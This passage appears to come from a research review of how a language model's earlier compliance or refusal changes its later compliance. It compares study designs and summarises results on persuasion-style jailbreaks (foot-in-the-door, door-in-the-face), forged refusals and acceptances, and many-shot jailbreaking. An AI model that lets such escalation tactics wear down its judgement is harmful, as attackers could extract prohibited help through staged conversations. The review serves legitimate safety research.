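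Keeping the user's messages and replacing only the model's replies isolates the effect more precisely. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded conversations in which a user explained a task bit by bit, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. They scored tasks such as coding and mathematics, not refusals, but the same design would work for compliance.

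Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the transcript, so Li and colleagues ran another version in which they repeated "Acknowledged" until the replacement had as many words as the original. This controls only roughly for length, because models process text as word fragments and the number of fragments still differed.

They also reran some conversations without editing them. This control matters when researchers choose conversations that went badly. Suppose a task succeeds half the time regardless of the earlier replies, and a researcher edits only conversations that failed. Half of the edited reruns will succeed, which looks like a large benefit from the edit, but half of the unedited reruns would succeed too.

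In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite all the later ones. The result measures the total effect of changing that reply, including any indirect effect through the later ones.

To measure the effect of an earlier yes, the researcher needs two transcripts, one in which the model complied with the earlier request and one in which it refused. A reply of "Acknowledged" doesn't work in either transcript because it is neither compliance nor refusal.

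### Writing the earlier reply

A researcher can write the model's first answer and insert it as if it were the model's own, using "Yes" in one transcript and "No" in another. If everything else is identical, any difference in the model's second answer must come from that one word. Armstrong (2026) used this method in *Written Once, Read Differently* with simple opinion questions, such as whether chess is a sport, followed by whether it is physically demanding. The study used open models, so Armstrong could read the probabilities of the second answer directly instead of sampling many replies.

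Replies to requests that a model might refuse are harder to match. A realistic refusal differs from a realistic compliant reply in length, tone and content, and any of these differences could affect the next reply.

In a similar experiment on hiring, the economists Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013, *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*) sent about 12,000 fictitious applications to about 3,000 real job advertisements in 100 US cities. They randomly chose how long each applicant had been unemployed. Employers were less likely to invite applicants who had been unemployed longer to an interview, with most of the decline over the first eight months. Other differences between applicants can't explain this decline because the length of unemployment was random.

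The applicants were fictitious, so the experiment measured how employers react to a record of unemployment, but not how unemployment affects workers themselves, for example by reducing their skills or confidence. An experiment that edits a language model's transcript misses much less of the effect of an earlier yes, because the transcript is normally all that carries over from one turn to the next.

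A model, however, may treat a forged reply as text it did not write, whereas an employer cannot know that the record is invented. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, first found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it favoured independent or blockbuster video games. They then inserted replies that favoured the opposite choice. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said that the inserted text was not its own in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on where they had inserted it. It never disowned text that it had written.

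A model may also return to its usual behaviour without identifying the forgery. When Wang and colleagues forged a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference in 28% of trials but still said the forged reply was its own. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models disowned a reply, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they abandoned that preference. Even if a forged yes imitates the model's style, it may therefore have less influence than a real one when the model would almost never grant the request.

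Forged messages can also contain technical clues. In one test, the software that reloaded old messages had added hidden formatting tags to them. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason to think the messages weren't its own, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags.

An experiment with forged text could miss an effect that the model's own text would have. Related evidence comes from the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage models from choosing blackmail in a fictional scenario by adding sentences to their reasoning, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by people or taken from other contexts usually had little effect on the final decision. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled many continuations from the model and selected one that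 expressed the idea they wanted, and for some targets the blackmail disappeared entirely.

### Branching

Branching uses only replies that the model itself produced. The researcher sends a first request, samples many replies from the same transcript and saves each as a separate conversation. A judge labels the replies, and the researcher then sends the same next request in every conversation.

Because the sampling software picks each reply at random, it in effect runs a randomised experiment. The branches that complied and those that refused all began with the same request in the same transcript, so neither group had an easier request. If later compliance differs between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the text of the first replies.

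Suppose a researcher asks a model to call him a bozo and samples 100 replies, and the model complies in 40 of them. He then continues each of the 100 conversations by asking the model to call him a jerk.

| First reply | Conversations | "Jerk" request succeeds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Refused | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 42% |

The estimated effect of the first yes is 30 percentage points. If the first reply made no difference, we would expect about 17 successes in the first group and 25 in the second. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 49 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

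The gap could arise because the earlier yes raised compliance or because the earlier refusal lowered it. Cold requests, made with no earlier exchange, help separate the two effects. If the model grants 30% of cold requests for "jerk", the same as after a refusal, the yes seems to have raised compliance and the refusal to have had no effect. If it grants 60%, the same as after a yes, only the refusal seems to have had an effect, by making the model stricter. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because cold conversations lack the user's first message as well as the model's reply.

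A developer may care more about the effect across all conversations. If every first reply were a typical refusal, we would expect the second request to succeed 30% of the time instead of 42%. The drop would be 12 points rather than 30 because the model made the earlier concession in only 40% of conversations.

### Comparing like with like

If an experiment uses more than one first request, the researcher has to calculate the gap separately for each and then average the gaps. Pooling the conversations first would let differences between the requests affect the result again. In the earlier example of a model that grants half of all requests 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the pooled gap is 64 points even though the gap within each request is zero.

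Averaging the separate gaps does not cause the "hot hand" bias that affects short sequences of coin flips, where the same flip can count both as an outcome and as the event before the next outcome. In a two-turn branching experiment, the first reply is used only to define the groups, and only the second counts as an outcome.

The randomisation also depends on the model staying the same. If a provider ran some conversations entirely on a different version of the model, the version could affect both replies and create a false link between them. Eight of the nine model names Jordan used could point to a newer version without notice, so collecting all the branches within a short period is sensible.

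The software must also produce varied replies. Jordan compared pairs of final replies to the same request under the same condition, and 23% of the pairs from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol at default settings were word-for-word identical. A hundred branches from such a model may contain far fewer than a hundred different replies.

### Requests that never vary

Branching can't compare the effects of answering and refusing if the model always does the same one, and the comparison is poor if it nearly always does. Of the prompts that a model refused once in Jordan's screening, only 2 to 15%, depending on the model, turned out later to be ones it sometimes answered and sometimes refused.

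The estimate therefore describes borderline requests. An earlier yes could have a different effect on requests the model almost always refuses, which are often the ones developers worry about most. Researchers can study those requests by forging a yes, or by branching from an easier first request and making the difficult request next. The second option works only if the model sometimes complies with the difficult request.

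### What a yes contains

A judge can label two very different replies as compliance. One might call the user a bozo and stop, while another offers a list of insults that includes "jerk". In the second case, the model can grant the next request by repeating what it has already written.

Suppose 10 of the 40 complying replies in the first example contained such a list, and the next request succeeded after all 10. It also succeeded after 14 of the other 30, or 47%. The success rate after a refusal was 30%, so the effect of a plain yes is about 17 points instead of 30. Both figures are valid, but the larger one includes the effect of useful material in the earlier reply.

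This happened in Jordan's experiment, where the inflated request asked for a full ranking and the smaller request asked for only one name from such a ranking. Jordan's team read 15 first replies from Opus 5 by hand, and four already contained the full ranking. A researcher could exclude this kind of help by choosing a next request whose answer cannot appear in the first reply.

By sampling several continuations from each first reply, say ten, the researcher could estimate how often each particular yes leads to another and see whether all of them make later compliance more likely or only a few do. Because the ten continuations share the same first reply, they provide less information about the average effect than ten separate conversations would.

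### Hidden reasoning and filters

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its visible reply, and that text can largely determine whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled five replies from each chain. On all four open models they tested, replies that shared a chain were more alike than replies that shared only a prompt.

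They then used sentence-level resampling to find where in the reasoning the outcome was settled. For prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, they kept the first sentence of a chain and had the model complete the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. If the outcomes vary after one sentence but all the completions are refusals after the next, the added sentence probably settled the outcome. In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence was often enough, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes, one to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

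When an experiment branches across turns, its interpretation depends on whether the service keeps the model's reasoning in the transcript. If the next turn begins without the reasoning, only the visible reply can affect the next one. If the reasoning stays, the comparison is still fair because sampling produced the reasoning and the reply together. But the researcher can't tell whether the visible yes or the reasoning, which outsiders may be unable to read, affected the next reply.

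Some providers also run filters that block a message before the model answers or hide its reply afterwards. Jordan recorded these blocks separately from the model's own refusals. A filter that reads the whole conversation could block the next turn because the previous reply contained prohibited material. The blocks would then hide an effect of the earlier yes on the model, though they would still show what a user of the product experiences.

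### Keeping the failed first steps

Many experiments assign the requests in a conversation but not the model's replies. One group receives only the difficult request, and another receives an easier request first. Some models will refuse the easier request, and researchers may be tempted to drop those conversations because the first step failed.

Dropping conversations in which the model refused the first request can create an effect where none exists. Suppose half of the topics are easy, and on these the model grants the first request 90% of the time and the difficult one 60% of the time. On the other half, the rates are 30% and 10%. Suppose also that the first reply has no influence on the second. The difficult request then succeeds 35% of the time, whether it follows the first request or is made cold. But among conversations in which the model granted the first request, three quarters are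 about easy topics, so the difficult request succeeds about 48% of the time. Comparing this with the 35% for cold requests would suggest that the earlier yes raised compliance by 13 points.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing all conversations by their assigned condition, including those in which the first step failed. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Fresh and Shin describe the same problem with people. A therapist and an internet troll may both talk to a chatbot set up to be rude, but the therapist may steer it back to politeness while the troll provokes it further. Researchers who compared people by how rude their conversations became would partly be comparing therapists with trolls.

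Jordan used this analysis for the main results and kept the replies on which the judges disagreed. For prompts from public benchmarks, the judges disagreed on 18% of cold replies and 11% of replies in longer conversations. Leaving those replies out would have removed a larger share from the cold side of the comparison.

However, the result reflects the whole procedure, including the user's opening message, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the model's yes. Forged replies mostly avoid this problem because the experimenter assigns the earlier reply itself. In branching, it is safe to sort conversations by the first reply because each comparison stays within one request.

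### More requests or more repetitions?

The confidence interval in the worked example covers only the uncertainty about one pair of requests. Another pair might show no effect, or the opposite one. If the true effect varies between requests with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average effect over n requests is

√((σ² + s²/r) / n)

where r is the number of repetitions per request and s²/r is the sampling noise that remains after them. More repetitions reduce only the second term. More requests reduce both.

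On Opus 5, Jordan estimated that the effect of the earlier refused request varied between items with a standard deviation of 31 points. With 60 items, increasing the repetitions from one to ten narrowed the margin of error only from 12.9 to 8.6 points, and even unlimited repetitions would have left it at about 7.9. With ten repetitions, increasing the number of items from 10 to 60 narrowed the margin of error from 19.4 to 8.7 points.

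Branching needs several replies per request, because a request contributes nothing unless it gets at least one yes and one no. Ten replies are nearly always enough when the chance of a yes is 40%, but only about 18% of the time when the chance is 2%. A researcher who can run 2,000 conversations about borderline requests will therefore usually learn more from 200 requests with ten branches each than from 20 requests with 100 branches each.

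### Has anyone branched whole conversations?

No published study appears to have sampled many replies to each request, followed every reply with the same next request, and compared later compliance between replies to the same first request, though several come close.

Repeated runs of the same scenario can diverge, as branching requires. *FIGS* (2026), a study of how chatbots give in to users' opinions, ran the same ten-turn scenarios more than once. When two runs of a scenario ended with different verdicts on the chatbot's behaviour, they had first diverged at turn 4.2 on average. But the runs could differ in what the user raised as well as in how the chatbot replied.

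*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, continued 270 conversations from saved first replies. When the first reply had broken one of the benchmark's rules, 67 to 69% of the replies at each later turn also broke one. Each model had only one saved reply per query, so there was no first reply from that model to the same query that followed the rules and could serve as a comparison. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) creates several branches from a saved conversation, but it varies the user's message instead of the model's reply.

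The closest experiment on whole conversations comes from mental health research. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a model play vulnerable users and looked for the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply in each conversation. They continued 482 conversations twice, once with that reply kept and once with it replaced by a safer rewrite. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the rewrite. Over five turns, the difference averaged about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale and showed no clear sign of fading.

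The safer replies were edits, though, so they may have been unlike anything the chatbot would have written. The judge also saw the original or rewritten reply when scoring the later ones, which could have influenced those scores.

Jordan's records may already contain most of the data needed for a branching analysis. Each model received the same opening message and the same final request ten times per item, with its own reply in between. Opus 5 granted the final request 42% of the time after a clear refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. Those figures pool all 60 items, so they mix any effect of the first reply with differences between items. Jordan plans to release the judges' labels for every conversation, which would let anyone compare conversations within each item. First replies that already contained the answer would still need separate treatment.

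## What happens when the model's earlier reply is changed?

Psychologists studied how a person's answer to one request affects their answer to the next long before anyone tested this in language models. In 1966, Freedman and Fraser described the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request should make someone more likely to agree to a bigger one. In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues described the door-in-the-face technique, in which the requester first asks for so much that the other person refuses, which should make that person more likely to agree to a smaller request.

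Jordan reviews the evidence for the door-in-the-face technique. In the original field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the smaller request. A preregistered replication in 2021 found the effect again. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find a much weaker effect, with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.15. One of them estimates that the technique multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.46, which would raise a 30% chance to 38%, whereas in the original experiment it multiplied the odds by five. The effect also requires a single continuing interaction and a good cause, and an outrageous opening request can make people less likely to agree than if they had heard only the smaller one.

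### Starting with an easier request

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven persuasion techniques on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked the models for instructions for making six regulated substances. For each combination of model, substance and technique, they ran 500 conversations with a persuasive prompt and 500 with a control prompt, for a total of 126,000.

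One of the study's techniques, called commitment, is foot-in-the-door. The user first makes an easier request about a related substance, then asks about the regulated one. Models complied at least partly in 83% of these conversations, compared with 47% when the user asked only about the regulated substance.

Jordan reports that compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku 4.5 gained only 15.9 points, but it had little room to gain more because it already complied in a little over 80% of the control conversations. That figure is inferred from the three models' control average of 47%. Haiku's odds of complying rose by a larger factor than GPT-5 mini's.

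Jordan describes the earlier compliance as scripted. If so, every conversation in the commitment group showed the model complying with the easier request, so the rise in later compliance can't come from dropping conversations in which the model refused that request.

The larger problem is that the control has no earlier turn. The commitment conversations contain an extra user message as well as the model's compliance, and the model's answer about a related substance may include material that helps with the next answer. We therefore can't tell how much of the 36-point rise comes from the earlier compliance itself.

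The study's other control prompts show how much the user's wording can matter. These prompts were used with the same models and substances, and each published example is a single message with no earlier reply. Average compliance ranged from 19% with the control for flattery to 57% with the control for social proof, a wider gap than the one between the commitment prompt and its control.

The 2025 pilot, in which GPT-4o mini always called the user a jerk after calling him a bozo, has the same weakness. Meincke and colleagues also asked the model how to make a regulated anaesthetic. Compliance rose from 0.7% to 100% when the model had first explained how to make a common flavouring. The flavouring question is harmless, so the model had conceded nothing by answering it. The two questions differed only in the name of the substance, and the model may simply have continued the pattern.

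Another pair of prompts in the pilot kept the model's first reply the same and changed only the user's first message. The user said he had a task, the model offered to help, and the user then asked it to call him a jerk. The model complied in 13% of conversations when the user had said there was unlimited time, and in 85% when he had said there were only 60 seconds. The model had agreed to help in both cases, so its agreement can't explain the difference. The 13% rate was also lower than the 19% for the same request made without the earlier exchange, so a general offer of help did not make the model more compliant.

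The results on GPT-4o mini were also unusually strong. When Meincke and colleagues repeated the pilot on the larger GPT-4o, compliance across the seven techniques rose only from 23% to 33%. Even these figures exclude 22 of the 49 combinations of technique and request, in which compliance was already 100% without persuasion or stayed at zero with it.

### Replacing a refusal with a yes

The 3R-Bench benchmark, from *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of the model's reply. It uses 150 real questions from a public computer security forum. Three experts agreed that 50 were clearly harmless, 50 were ambiguous and 50 were high-risk. An ambiguous question might involve a technique that both defenders and attackers use, or leave out whether the user has permission to test the system.

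For the ambiguous questions, the researchers forged conversations in which the user asks the same question three times. They wrote the assistant's first two replies, using either the same answer twice or the same refusal twice, and the model being tested wrote only the third. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so any systematic difference in the third reply must come from the forged replies.

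Eight models each answered the 50 questions after forged refusals, after forged acceptances and with no earlier exchange. They complied in 57.8% of cases after the refusals, 75.3% with no earlier exchange and 81.0% after the acceptances. State dependence accounts for the difference of 23 percentage points between refusals and acceptances (95% confidence interval 17 to 30).

The table shows the percentage of ambiguous questions with which each model complied.

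| Model | After forged refusals | Cold | After forged acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 | 94 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 60 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 50 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 66 | 72 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50 | 66 | 88 |
| GLM-5 | 38 | 76 | 94 |
| Qwen3-Next | 92 | 96 | 100 |

The forged refusals lowered compliance in every model. The acceptances raised it in all but Sonnet 4.6, although the gains for Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-Next were only one or two replies. Sonnet complied less often after an acceptance than after a refusal, but with 50 replies in each version, that difference could be chance. Its drop from 94% when asked without an earlier exchange to 70% after an acceptance is less likely to be chance.

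Yang and colleagues conclude that refusals have the stronger effect, since they lowered compliance by 17.5 percentage points from the cold rate while acceptances raised it by only 5.75. Part of this difference arises because the cold rate was 75%, which left compliance three times as much room to fall as to rise. Refusals removed 23% of the compliant replies, and acceptances removed 23% of the non-compliant ones. Refusals still had the larger effect on the odds of compliance, dividing them by 2.2 while acceptances multiplied them by 1.4.

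The evidence that an acceptance raises compliance is also weaker than the evidence that a refusal lowers it. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 questions, five models and three replies in each condition, compliance was 74.3% after refusals, 93.0% cold and 90.0% after acceptances. The gain disappeared, but a cold rate of 93% left little room for one. In another check, with ten ambiguous questions and all eight models, compliance was 6 to 10 points higher after acceptances than cold in each of three rounds, the first of which reused replies from the main experiment.

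### Does the yes have to be about the same thing?

When a forged reply has already answered the question, the model may be able to comply by repeating it. Yang and colleagues checked this with 20 ambiguous questions and an unrelated history in which the assistant helps a user who asks about resetting a password. They matched the lengths of the forged replies.

Models complied with 42% of the questions after refusals, 68% after the unrelated acceptances and 77% after acceptances of the same question. Copying the earlier answer can't explain the rise from 42% to 68%, because an answer about resetting a password contains nothing the model could reuse. Copying may explain some of the further rise to 77%.

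This still doesn't prove that helping with one task makes a model more likely to help with another. The refusals may have lowered compliance by 26 points while the password conversation had no effect. To find out, we would need the compliance rate for the same 20 questions asked cold, which Yang and colleagues don't report separately. A version with an unrelated refusal would also help, because the password history changes the topic as well as the assistant's response.

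Refusals had almost no effect on how the models answered the clearly harmless questions. Even after two forged refusals, the models complied in 397 of 400 cases, so they did not just continue to refuse whatever the user asked.

The labels seem fairly reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the replies, including its own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with it on 60 of 64. Three experts reviewed another 200, chosen to include many borderline cases, and confirmed every label after discussion.

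### Helping with parts of the task first

In another 3R-Bench experiment, models complied less when the assistant had helped earlier in the dialogue, although compliance should rise if helping makes a model more likely to help again. Yang and colleagues wrote dialogues in which the assistant explains the subject of a question, assesses whether the task is feasible and gives a limited demonstration. The user then asks for another version of the demonstration.

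Across 75 questions and eight models, compliance fell from 74.2% when the user asked the original question without the dialogue to 57.2% after it. When the user also complained that the demonstration didn't work, compliance was 60.3%. In a smaller repeat, compliance fell much more, from 78.0% to 39.0%, and the complaint lowered it further instead of raising it.

Compliance fell most on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 89% to 27%. It fell from 96% to 49% on Opus 4.6 and from 61% to 20% on MiniMax M2.5. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, complied more often after the dialogue, but much of their increase seems to come from their provider's filter, which blocked 29 of their cold requests and none of the dialogues. Their combined total of compliant replies rose by 22, and 14 of the blocked requests received a compliant reply in the dialogue.

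The dialogue may have given the models more evidence of the user's purpose. Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that remained compliant. But compliance with harmless questions also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180, so evidence of a harmful purpose can't be the whole explanation.

The dialogues don't isolate the effect of the earlier help. The last message asks for another demonstration instead of repeating the original question, and models may be less willing to write a demonstration than to answer a general question. The experiment also didn't include a version in which the assistant refused the earlier steps. It does show that a history full of helpful replies doesn't guarantee further help.

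### When the model has just refused something bigger

In Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment, the model itself wrote both replies. The modest request asks for one negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The inflated request asks the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and say that anyone who disagrees is a fool or brainwashed.

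Jordan started with 400 candidate requests, most of them written by a language model, and kept the 116 that Opus 5 refused at least once in four cold attempts. Removing near-duplicates left 60. Opus 5 had probably refused some of these only by chance, so Jordan measured cold compliance again in the main experiment instead of using the screening results as the baseline.

Each model received every request ten times in each condition. The table gives the percentage of modest requests with which it complied.

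| Model | Cold | After a harmless question | After the inflated version | After an unrelated inflated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | 44.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | 13.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
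| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The last column comes from a separate round of conversations, whose cold rates were within about two points of those shown.

Making the inflated request first raised compliance with the modest one on four Anthropic models and lowered it on GPT-5.6 Sol, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. The choice of requests doesn't explain why the direction differs between models. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when the modest request was made on its own. But for 29 of the 60 requests, making the inflated request first raised compliance on Opus 5 and lowered it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for none did it do the reverse.

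Opus 5 fully refused only 57.5% of the inflated requests, and some of its other replies already contained the answer to the modest request. Jordan therefore also compared only the conversations with a clear refusal against cold attempts at the same requests. In that comparison, the gain on Opus 5 was 34 points with each request weighted equally and 27 with each conversation weighted equally, so leaked answers can't account for most of the effect.

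### What the unrelated refusal shows

An inflated request about another topic, which the models also usually refused, still raised compliance above the cold rate by 17 points on Opus 5 and 11 points on Opus 4.5. It made little difference on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and lowered compliance on the other five models by 12 to 31 points.

All nine models complied more often after a related inflated request than after an unrelated one. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points, and on seven models it was too large to attribute to chance. Jordan interprets this as models responding to the user settling for less, as people do. The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, that a sudden change of subject makes models less likely to comply.

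On Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, compliance was already so low that the drop after a harmless question could be due to chance. Jordan also tested six models on other kinds of request, using prompts from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Asking a harmless question before these prompts had no effect or raised compliance slightly, so a model doesn't always comply less once a conversation has begun.

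The gains from an inflated request also disappeared on the benchmark prompts, where no model's compliance rose by more than chance would explain. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points, but with only 30 prompts, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7. Most of the refused benchmark prompts are requests for something the user could use, such as instructions or code, while the 60 requests in the main experiment are only for an opinion.

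Jordan suggests that this matters because models tend to stay consistent with the reasons they gave for refusing. A model that declined to publish an "objective" ranking can still name one agency as a matter of opinion without contradicting itself. If it refused to write some code, a shorter version of that code is still what it refused to write. In a small test on benchmark prompts, an inflated request raised compliance by 20 points when the user wanted only an opinion or explanation and lowered it by 12 when the user wanted something usable. Jordan takes the result as evidence of the effect's direction but not its size, because the test used a single reply per condition and pooled six models.

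Another possible explanation is that some models recognise the tactic and resist it. Meincke and colleagues saw models comment on persuasion attempts in their reasoning. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) quotes two of the researchers as saying that compliance rates "plummet" when this happens. Jordan found that none of the 5,400 replies that followed an inflated request mentioned a persuasion tactic. This makes the explanation less likely for these experiments, although a model could recognise a tactic without mentioning it in its visible reply.

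### The same models in different experiments

Jordan's study also tested all three models from the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of earlier exchange added to the compliance rate, compared with making the request with no earlier exchange.

| Model | Answered an easier, similar request (Meincke and colleagues) | Answered a harmless question (Jordan) | Received an inflated request (Jordan) |
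|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +33.1 | −34.5 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +59.9 | −10.5 | −2.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | +15.9 | −29.5 | −16.0 |

All three models became more compliant after answering an earlier request in one experiment and less compliant in the other. So answering one request doesn't have a fixed effect on the next, even for a single model. The effect may depend on how similar the two requests are. Meincke and colleagues' users asked for the same kind of thing twice. Jordan's harmless question, such as what services advertising agencies offer, is quite unlike a request to name the worst agency.

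We can't be sure of this, because the final requests also differed. They were for chemical instructions in one study and opinions in the other. Meincke and colleagues also counted partial answers as compliance, which Jordan did not. They used GPT-5 mini, one of the models they were testing, as the judge, though people who checked 70 of the conversations mostly agreed with its scores.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both Jordan's experiment and 3R-Bench, and its compliance fell in both, by 15.5 points after an inflated request and by 12 points after forged refusals. This happened even though one study used opinions and the other used questions about computer security.

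Anthropic's Opus models changed in opposite directions after a refusal. In 3R-Bench, forged refusals lowered Opus 4.6's compliance from 94% to 74%, while in Jordan's experiment, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 both complied more after refusing an inflated request. Jordan's explanation would fit this pattern, because the user in 3R-Bench repeats the question the assistant has just refused, so complying would contradict the refusal, whereas the user in Jordan's experiment asks for less. But the two experiments used different versions of Opus and different kinds of request, and nobody has tested both designs on the same version with the same requests.

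### Do forged replies give the right answer?

The 23-point difference in 3R-Bench is the clearest evidence here that a model's earlier reply affects its next one, but it depends on forged text. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a forged yes may have less influence than a real one. If so, the effect of real replies could be larger than 23 points.

On the other hand, the experiment could overstate the effect of a single natural reply. In the forged conversations, the user repeats a question and gets the same reply twice, word for word, and two refusals may have more influence than one. It is also odd for a user to repeat a question after getting a full answer, which might affect the next reply.

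Sonnet 4.6's lower compliance after forged acceptances might be a reaction to text it would not have written, or the model may have become more cautious after seeing two full answers to an ambiguous question. 3R-Bench can't distinguish these explanations because it has no conversations in which Sonnet itself gave the earlier answers.

A better test would compare forged replies with real ones that say the same thing, or change who appears to have written a given reply. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral judgements, takes the second approach. It plants a position that the model would not usually take and attributes it to the model's own earlier answer, to the user or to a different AI model. If the position had the same influence whoever appeared to hold it, the content of the text would be enough to explain the effect, without any tendency for the model to stay consistent with its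 past answers.

Jordan's results don't depend on forged text, but the user's opening message changes along with the reply. Neither experiment is conclusive alone. But GPT-5.6 Sol complied less after both real and forged refusals, so forgery is probably not the only reason that refusals lower its compliance.

### Would the effects hold for other requests?

All three research groups concentrated on requests that models sometimes grant and sometimes refuse. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, Yang and colleagues made their main comparison on ambiguous questions, and Jordan required at least one refusal from Opus 5. The average effect across all requests people make is therefore probably much smaller.

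The limited evidence on requests further from the borderline supports this. Forged refusals hardly affected harmless questions in 3R-Bench. In a side experiment on Haiku 4.5, Jordan included 100 benchmark prompts that had been either always refused or always answered in earlier cold attempts. Asked cold, Haiku complied 5.6% of the time when these prompts asked for opinions or explanations and 2.3% of the time when they asked for something usable. Making an inflated request first lowered these rates by 4.0 and 0.7 percentage points. An earlier concession might affect compliance with such prompts differently.

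Changing what the user asks for had a much larger effect than changing the earlier conversation. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a benchmark prompt asking for something usable, and had another model rewrite the prompt to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The original models then received each new prompt four times with no earlier conversation, and in 263 of the 265 cases they never refused. Jordan would have expected about 29 such cases if rewriting had made no difference.

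## Do many example dialogues work in the same way?

A language model is more likely to comply with a request when the prompt is first filled with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies. The researcher controls how many dialogues the model reads, which makes their effect easier to isolate than in most recorded conversations. But the model itself did not give in during those dialogues, so it may simply be copying a pattern.

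In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) put up to several hundred such dialogues, written by another model, into a single prompt. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and added the request they wanted to test. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. In one mild task, the user asked a harmless question, and the attack succeeded if the model insulted the user in its answer. On yes/no questions about personality, about 128 examples were enough to make five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, give the answers of a malevolent character.

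### Why easy requests can't explain the rise

In a many-shot experiment, the researcher can test the same final requests with every number of examples. The easy requests therefore don't drop out early, as they do when conversations stop at the first success.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 final requests from each of four sets. They started with no example dialogues and added more in steps, keeping the earlier ones each time. The table shows the percentage of replies that one of their judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labeled inappropriate.

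| Final requests | No examples | 4 examples | Most examples tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions, with insults in the examples | 2 | 42 | 96 (48 examples) |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5 | 4 | 44 (48 examples) |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1 | 6 | 29 (48 examples) |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1 | 3 | 21 (28 examples) |

The added text must have caused the rise in the curve, because the requests in the first and last columns are the same. The model also replied only once to each prompt, and no attacker adapted the examples to its replies.

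### What the power law describes

Anil and colleagues chose a particular prohibited reply to each final request and measured the probability that the model would produce it. They found that the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over requests, follows a power law:

C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and α determines how quickly they take effect. C sets the height of the curve, and K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows.

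Suppose the prohibited reply is the single word "yes", with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples then halves the negative logarithm of its probability, from 4 with one example to 0.25 with 256. The chance of a "yes" is 1.8% with one example, 14% with four, 37% with 16, 61% with 64 and 78% with 256.

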